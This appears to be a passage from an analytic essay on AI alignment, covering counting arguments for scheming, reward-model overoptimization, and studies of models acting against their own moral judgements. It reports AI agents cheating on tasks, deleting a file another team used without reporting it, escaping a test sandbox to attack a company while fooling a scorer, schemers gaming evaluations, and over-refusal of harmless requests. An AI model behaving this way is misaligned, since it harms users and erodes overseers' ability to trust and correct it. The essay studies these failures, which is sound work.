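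Experiments with simple agents illustrate both points. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would still have fit the data, but the agent learned the intended one, presumably because it was simpler. A schemer's goal is harder to rule out this way, because the schemer would also collect the coin wherever it was.

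### What are the right things to count?

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the center, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint, so there is no single correct answer until we specify how to draw the line. Belrose similarly objects to the claim that the space of possible minds is enormously broad, since nobody has a non-arbitrary way to measure it. Minds that learn from similar data might also arrive at similar values,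 much as separate species evolve similar features.

In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space under almost any way of measuring it, unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces animals with legs. The result depends on what the process selects for, and nobody knows how hard it is to design a process that reliably selects for not killing people.

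The commenter's condition matters a great deal for language models, because pretraining supplies this kind of information. A randomly chosen superintelligent network would have almost no chance of sharing human values. The commenter accepted that pretraining a network to predict human text could change those odds enormously, and that most of the work is finding out by how much.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. He claims only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless something makes it unlikely. Belrose and Pope think this version fails for the same reason as the strict one. One reply compares the looser argument to guessing where a stranger ate dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian. Without knowing the stranger's tastes, it is reasonable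 to take a Chinese restaurant seriously as a guess. Learning that the stranger prefers golf to the cinema, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, would tell us little about dinner. In the same way, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that they are biased towards some functions, but not whether that bias favours scheming.

Belrose and Pope also give direct reasons why these biases would disfavor scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to act completely differently when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. The result from *ALTA* fits the second point. But models that write out their reasoning can spread a long chain over many steps, so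 limited depth is a weaker obstacle for them.

They also parody the simplicity argument by claiming that a simplicity bias should favor overfitting, because a network that overfits could give the same answer to every input outside its training data, which is simpler than giving the right answers. The parody is unconvincing because the network would need the complicated function for its training data, the constant answer for everything else, and a way to tell training inputs from other inputs. That is more complicated than using one function throughout.

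More fundamentally, Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have goals in the sense that Hubinger's argument needs. They doubt that a network has a separate slot for its goal, since keeping its planning general enough to serve any goal would be inefficient, and they think that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behavior. They criticize the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims to eat flies or small black dots. Where the frog lives, the dots usually are flies, so natural selection can't favor one aim over the other. For Belrose and Pope, the frog behaves in a way that works in its surroundings, and there is no further fact about its aim. But a frog that eats only flies would behave differently from one that eats any small black dot if it were put in front of a screen with moving dots. If a model is likely to face situations very unlike its training, it matters which pattern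 it learned, whether or not we call that pattern a goal.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticisms of counting arguments don't support such a low figure on their own. Without the principle of indifference, having no good argument for scheming leaves its probability unknown, rather than close to zero. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training doesn't produce schemers, and their evidence is suggestive at best.

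### What if the feedback is wrong?

The discussion so far has assumed that the intended goal fits the training data perfectly. A 2026 restatement of the argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment drops this assumption. On this view, a simplicity bias helps networks generalize, though it helps skills more than values. The simplest function that fits a large amount of data about the world will contain a good description of the world, but the simplest function that fits human feedback will describe what the feedback rewarded, which may not be what the developers meant.

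For example, raters may reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones. Or a model with something like human empathy might spend time wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems is the best way to do good. It would score slightly lower than a model with a stranger goal that kept it completely focused on calculus. In both cases, training selects against the values the developers wanted, even though nothing looks unusual to them.

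A small number of systematic errors by raters can affect description length much more than the difference in length between two pointers does. Suppose that raters make 10,000 judgements and prefer a flattering answer to a better one in 100 of them. A model that has learned the rule "choose the better answer" needs about 800 bits to list which 100 cases are exceptions. The rule "choose what the rater will like" needs no exceptions, so even if it takes 50 bits more to state, it is about 750 bits shorter overall.

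This happens only if the errors are systematic. If the raters had clicked the wrong button 100 times at random, no short rule would predict the mistakes. Every goal would need the same list of exceptions, so the intended goal would be at no disadvantage. A simplicity bias therefore helps a network ignore random errors in its feedback, but leads it to learn systematic ones.

The restatement includes Soares's view that many different tasks teach skills, which makes skills less sensitive to flawed training. A model mistakenly trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would know less about the weather than its developers hoped, but it would still learn a lot. Even a model that cheats on its tasks may become more capable by working out how to cheat.

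The restatement also takes up Soares's point that experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong values. A model that wrongly expects the answers to problems with logarithms to start with the digit 2 will find that its calculations fail, and can fix the error. But if flawed feedback has taught a model to be nice and also to make people dependent on it, the model can judge those desires only by the values it already has. It may notice both desires, but it might drop either one. People likewise try to stay calm in exams, where an adrenaline response that evolved for meeting tigers gets in their way, but they don't try to correct the desires that Soares discussed in his analogy with evolution.

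The argument is strongest for a model whose values depend on nothing outside itself. A model can learn facts about what people want, so one that cared about getting them right would treat its own flattery as a mistake, much like a wrong logarithm. The restatement accepts this, but replies that developers would first have to instill that concern strongly enough to override the model's other desires. A partly successful attempt might still help, because a model that valued honesty more than pleasing people would have a reason to give up flattery even if nobody had trained it to.

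In Anthropic's work on Claude, the training on advice worked well only after Claude had rewritten its answers to fit the company's constitution. This shows that a model with imperfect conduct can help to improve that conduct when people supply an outside standard. Claude didn't start the process, so the example isn't evidence that values correct themselves without help.

OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits suggests that imperfect feedback can still teach much of what developers intend, since the automated scores used in training must have contained some mistakes. The experiment is less reassuring about scheming, because training brought no improvement there once refusals were excluded.

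Developers can also correct flawed feedback themselves if they notice what a model has learned from it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing their work directly. It is concerned with situations people can't check, where a model will behave well only if it has learned to do so for the right reasons.

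## Is the learned concept accurate, and does the model act on it?

Even if a language model has a compact concept of goodness that training can strengthen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would still have two objections, given on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they explain why the spread of good conduct from one topic to others gives them little reassurance about a superintelligence.

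Their first objection is that the concept is probably inaccurate. Many things usually, but not always, accompany goodness, and the model may have learned one of them instead. For example, its concept may give too much weight to social consensus and too little to discovering uncomfortable truths.

The second objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it. A language model switches easily between characters, so it can talk about ethics in one context and act unethically in another. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make a particular concept govern everything a system does, especially as the system grows more capable. In Barnett's terms, the model might understand human values, and even specify them on request, without caring about them.

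### How a good score can select bad outcomes

A hypothetical example shows why small inaccuracies could matter. An AI system rates plans with a learned moral score. For 9,999 plans in 10,000, the score equals the plan's true value, and these values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining plans are disasters with a true value of −10, but the system gives them a score of 10. Across all plans, score and value correlate at 0.98, and someone who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 90 percent chance of finding no error.

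Now the system generates some random plans and carries out the one with the highest score:

| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 |

Using the score to choose among a few plans helps, but a large search is likely to include one of the rare plans whose score is far too high, and the system will then choose it.

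A score's correlation with true value is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose a different score had a correlation of only 0.5 with true value, because of bell-shaped errors unrelated to that value. The highest-scoring of 100,000 plans would have a true value of about 2.2 on average, far better than the result in the table. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the score is wrong by the same amount for every output. The ranking stays correct, so selection does no harm. The first objection therefore requires an imperfect concept, options that the concept severely overrates, and a system that searches hard enough to find them.

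### Experiments with learned scores

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimized a language model's outputs to score highly on these imitations. The gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the problem appears under several training methods. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before.

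Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, M is the number of comparisons between two answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. Once a system has found the best answer the comparisons can identify, further optimization can raise the learned score but not the expected quality.

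The limit rises very slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons allow at most 5.2. Doubling the 3.8 limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 preferences from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

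These results don't transfer directly to moral concepts. The judge in the experiment was a neural network, so its scores may differ from what people value. The theorem also assumes the original model starts with no information about quality, so all the information comes from the comparisons. A pretrained model has already learned a lot about what people value, and the formula doesn't limit what that prior learning can contribute.

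The damage can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with an automatic score. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 other questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

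### Whose morality, and how rigid?

Inaccuracy also occurs without hard selection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that models can reproduce people's overall responses to classic moral dilemmas. But their judgements tend to be more rigid and absolute than people's, and lean towards the norms of Western, English-speaking societies.

The seriousness of this cultural skew depends on its cause. A model may have learned what people in other societies think but still default to Western norms. In that case, a short instruction naming another society could correct its answers. If it learned little about those societies in pretraining, no short instruction would help. A probe trained on labels from English-speaking raters couldn't distinguish these cases, and might not reveal the skew. Where societies disagree, no single set of verdicts can match all of them,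 so researchers have to choose a standard before they can measure accuracy.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite refusals of harmless requests as evidence that models handle obvious tradeoffs badly. Llama 2, a model from 2023, declined to explain how to gut a fish, saying that this wasn't an ethical activity. Safety training can still make models refuse more often. A 2026 OpenAI model trained on beneficial traits refused nearly twice as often as its baseline on a set of alignment tests, although some of those refusals may have been right.

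However, a model can refuse a harmless request without having a faulty concept of harm. When chat models refused harmless requests in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the models' activations at the end of the instruction still grouped those requests with other harmless ones, so their representation of harm was more accurate than their behavior. Excessive refusal may therefore be better evidence for the second objection than for the first.

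Better evidence of an inaccurate concept comes from cases where a rule and its purpose conflict. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents 264 such scenarios, which Reblitz-Richardson wrote with the help of two language models. In each one, someone who isn't present suffers a loss if the model obeys a written approval rule. The model can obey the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss.

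GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios when it had to answer immediately, but in 65 after reasoning. It switched from breaking the rule to obeying it in 42 scenarios, and from obeying to breaking it in 2. Reasoning also made OLMo-3, a newer model from Ai2, more likely to obey the rule. In Llama 3.1, reasoning mainly shifted choices towards contacting the approver.

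Reblitz-Richardson answered ten of the scenarios and chose to prevent the loss in nine. One person's answers to ten questions are a weak standard, and many developers want AI agents to respect approval rules even when the results are somewhat worse. But if the intended value is to avoid harming others, the models' reasoning followed something that usually accompanies that value and gave the wrong result where the two differed.

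### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

The main part of Reblitz-Richardson's study concerns the second objection. Reblitz-Richardson gave a model each scenario twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model said what a character ought to do, and in the other, it took that character's place and chose among the same options. For example, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, and her job depends on the bonus. The true average is 38 minutes. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should enter 38, but in Dana's place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

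Putting a model in the character's place might change its answers even with nothing at stake. Each scenario therefore had a twin without the temptation, and the effect of temptation is

E = (A − J) − (A0 − J0)

On 136 scenarios that had produced mixed or contradictory behavior, OLMo-3 had a 44 percent probability of choosing the wrong act when acting and a 26 percent probability of calling that act right when judging. In the twin scenarios, which lacked the temptation, the probabilities were 28 and 16 percent. The gap between acting and judging was 18 points with the temptation and 12 without it, so the temptation added 5.4 points (calculated before rounding). Much of the 12-point gap may have arisen because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

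In 19 percent of these scenarios, OLMo-3 usually did something it had judged wrong, compared with 10 percent of the twins. By this cruder count, the effect of temptation was barely distinguishable from zero. Reblitz-Richardson also selected the scenarios partly by the model's actions, so the 19 percent does not estimate how often the model acts against its judgement in general.

Inconsistent judgements could produce a false gap, and rewording a scenario changed whether OLMo-3 approved of the wrong act in 20 percent of cases. But the effect of temptation was larger, at 7.9 points, in the 67 scenarios where the model gave the same judgement under all four wordings. If random inconsistency had caused the gap, the effect would have been smaller in those scenarios.

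Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on 586 scenarios that were chosen without regard to any model's actions. Reblitz-Richardson also told each model to take the wrong action, to check that the test could detect a change in behavior.

| Model | Developer of the fine-tuning | Effect of temptation (points) | Effect of a direct order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 2.8 | 61.5 |
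| OLMo-3 7B | Ai2 | 1.8 | 49.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Ai2 | 0.1 | 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.8 | 51.9 |

The last three effects of temptation are indistinguishable from zero. The comparison between Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 is the most informative, because Meta and Ai2 started from the same pretrained network. Pretraining had taught both models the same things about morality, yet temptation measurably affected only Meta's. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that having a moral concept doesn't determine what a model does. It also shows that fine-tuning can produce a model on which temptation has no detectable effect, at least in short multiple-choice scenarios like these.

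Some of the gap may arise because a model doesn't apply its concept before acting. Asking Llama 3.1 to consider what was at stake lowered the probability of the wrong act by 35 points, compared with asking it to restate the situation at similar length. The reduction was 7.7 points for OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually ran out of space.

Other experiments have produced larger figures that are harder to interpret. In one by Strakhov and Claude (2025), which Reblitz-Richardson discusses, nine models reversed their choice in 47.6 percent of 351 cases when they were acting rather than judging. But each model answered only once in each role, so some of the reversals must be chance. The reversals also made models less willing to intervene more often than they made them more willing, so they don't look like models giving in to temptation.

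### Could moral knowledge explain who cheats?

The differences between current models are much larger when they work as agents on practical tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

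| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. Faisal reports that the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be as low as 1.2 percent or as high as 7.8 percent. But this uncertainty can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table, where one model cheated almost 80 times as often as the other.

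A difference in moral knowledge probably doesn't explain most of this gap. GPT-4 could already make ordinary moral judgements in 2023, and the moral ratings of Qwen2.5 7B, a small older model, matched people's almost perfectly. A Google model from 2026 very likely knows that people object to others deleting files they are using. OpenAI's record also suggests that knowledge isn't the main difference. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. By November, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating, though OpenAI's models very likely already knew in July that people disapprove of breaking into other companies' computers.

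A lack of knowledge could still explain part of the gap. A less careful agent might not check whether anyone is using a file, and so be ignorant of the situation rather than of morality. An agent might also fail to recognize a clever shortcut as cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which the institute thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding.

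Such misunderstandings probably don't explain the whole difference. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash would recognize only 40 percent of its cheating as wrong, it would still knowingly cheat in about 25 percent of runs, compared with at most 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model's answer afterward may also be an excuse, so it doesn't reliably measure what the model judged beforehand.

Some models recognized the problem before acting. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one such model. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

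Cheating also did not rise or fall consistently with capability, so AISI concludes that training methods strongly influence it. In separate simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A newer model can therefore behave worse than its predecessors, although it presumably knows at least as much about what people disapprove of.

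Gray Swan could test the explanation with Reblitz-Richardson's method, by asking each model, as an observer of the same scenarios, which actions count as cheating. If Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same answers, their moral knowledge could not explain why they behave differently.

### Does the concept have to be exact?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in a December 2025 talk. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but he doesn't think disaster follows from that.

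He contrasts language model training with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them pursue it directly. Language models learn human concepts of good and bad from text before fine-tuning shapes their motives, so training can at least use those concepts. He adds that people who count every badly behaved model as evidence that alignment is hard should also count well-behaved models as evidence that it is easier.

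This is a good reply to the claim that training has no suitable concepts to work with, and it fits Anthropic's success in training Claude on ethical advice. But models can also learn concepts of cheating, flattery and revenge from the same text. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 started with identical concepts but behaved differently, so a model needs more than an available concept to adopt it.

Carlsmith also argues that values need to be exactly right only in a system that will optimize the world without limit. He calls such a system a dictator of the universe, and wouldn't trust a human in that position either. Developers could instead build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown. He compares these refusals to the honesty of a person who won't lie but doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world. Someone with a slightly different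 idea of honesty would refuse to say slightly different things, and might be just as safe to live with.

In the example of the plans, suppose the system uses its moral score only as a filter, rejecting every plan that scores below zero and picking at random from the rest. It then chooses a disaster about once in 5,000 times, no matter how many plans it considers, and the average true value of its choices is about 0.8. It loses most of the benefit of choosing by score, but the flaw in the score rarely decides the outcome.

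The protection disappears if the system searches hard for something else among the plans that pass. If the disastrous plans that pass also made the most money, a system looking for profit would find them just as surely as one that maximized the moral score. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with ambitious long-term goals will look for ways around its rules, so the rules have to cover enough of the nearby alternatives. He doubts this is very hard, but he has no proof that it is easy. He also points out that nobody has shown that a disposition to accept correction is fragile in the way Yudkowsky thinks values are.

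His reply is therefore strongest for systems that choose among fairly ordinary options and that people can test before giving them more power. For example, an image classifier may work well on most new photographs even though someone who searches for the right pattern of noise can make it label a gorilla as a school bus.

Carlsmith would test an AI system thoroughly at a fixed level of capability and only then give it new options, so that its mind and its situation don't change at the same time. A sudden jump in capability or a new design would make those tests much less informative. If the system were scheming, the tests would be misleading, because it would choose its answers to pass.
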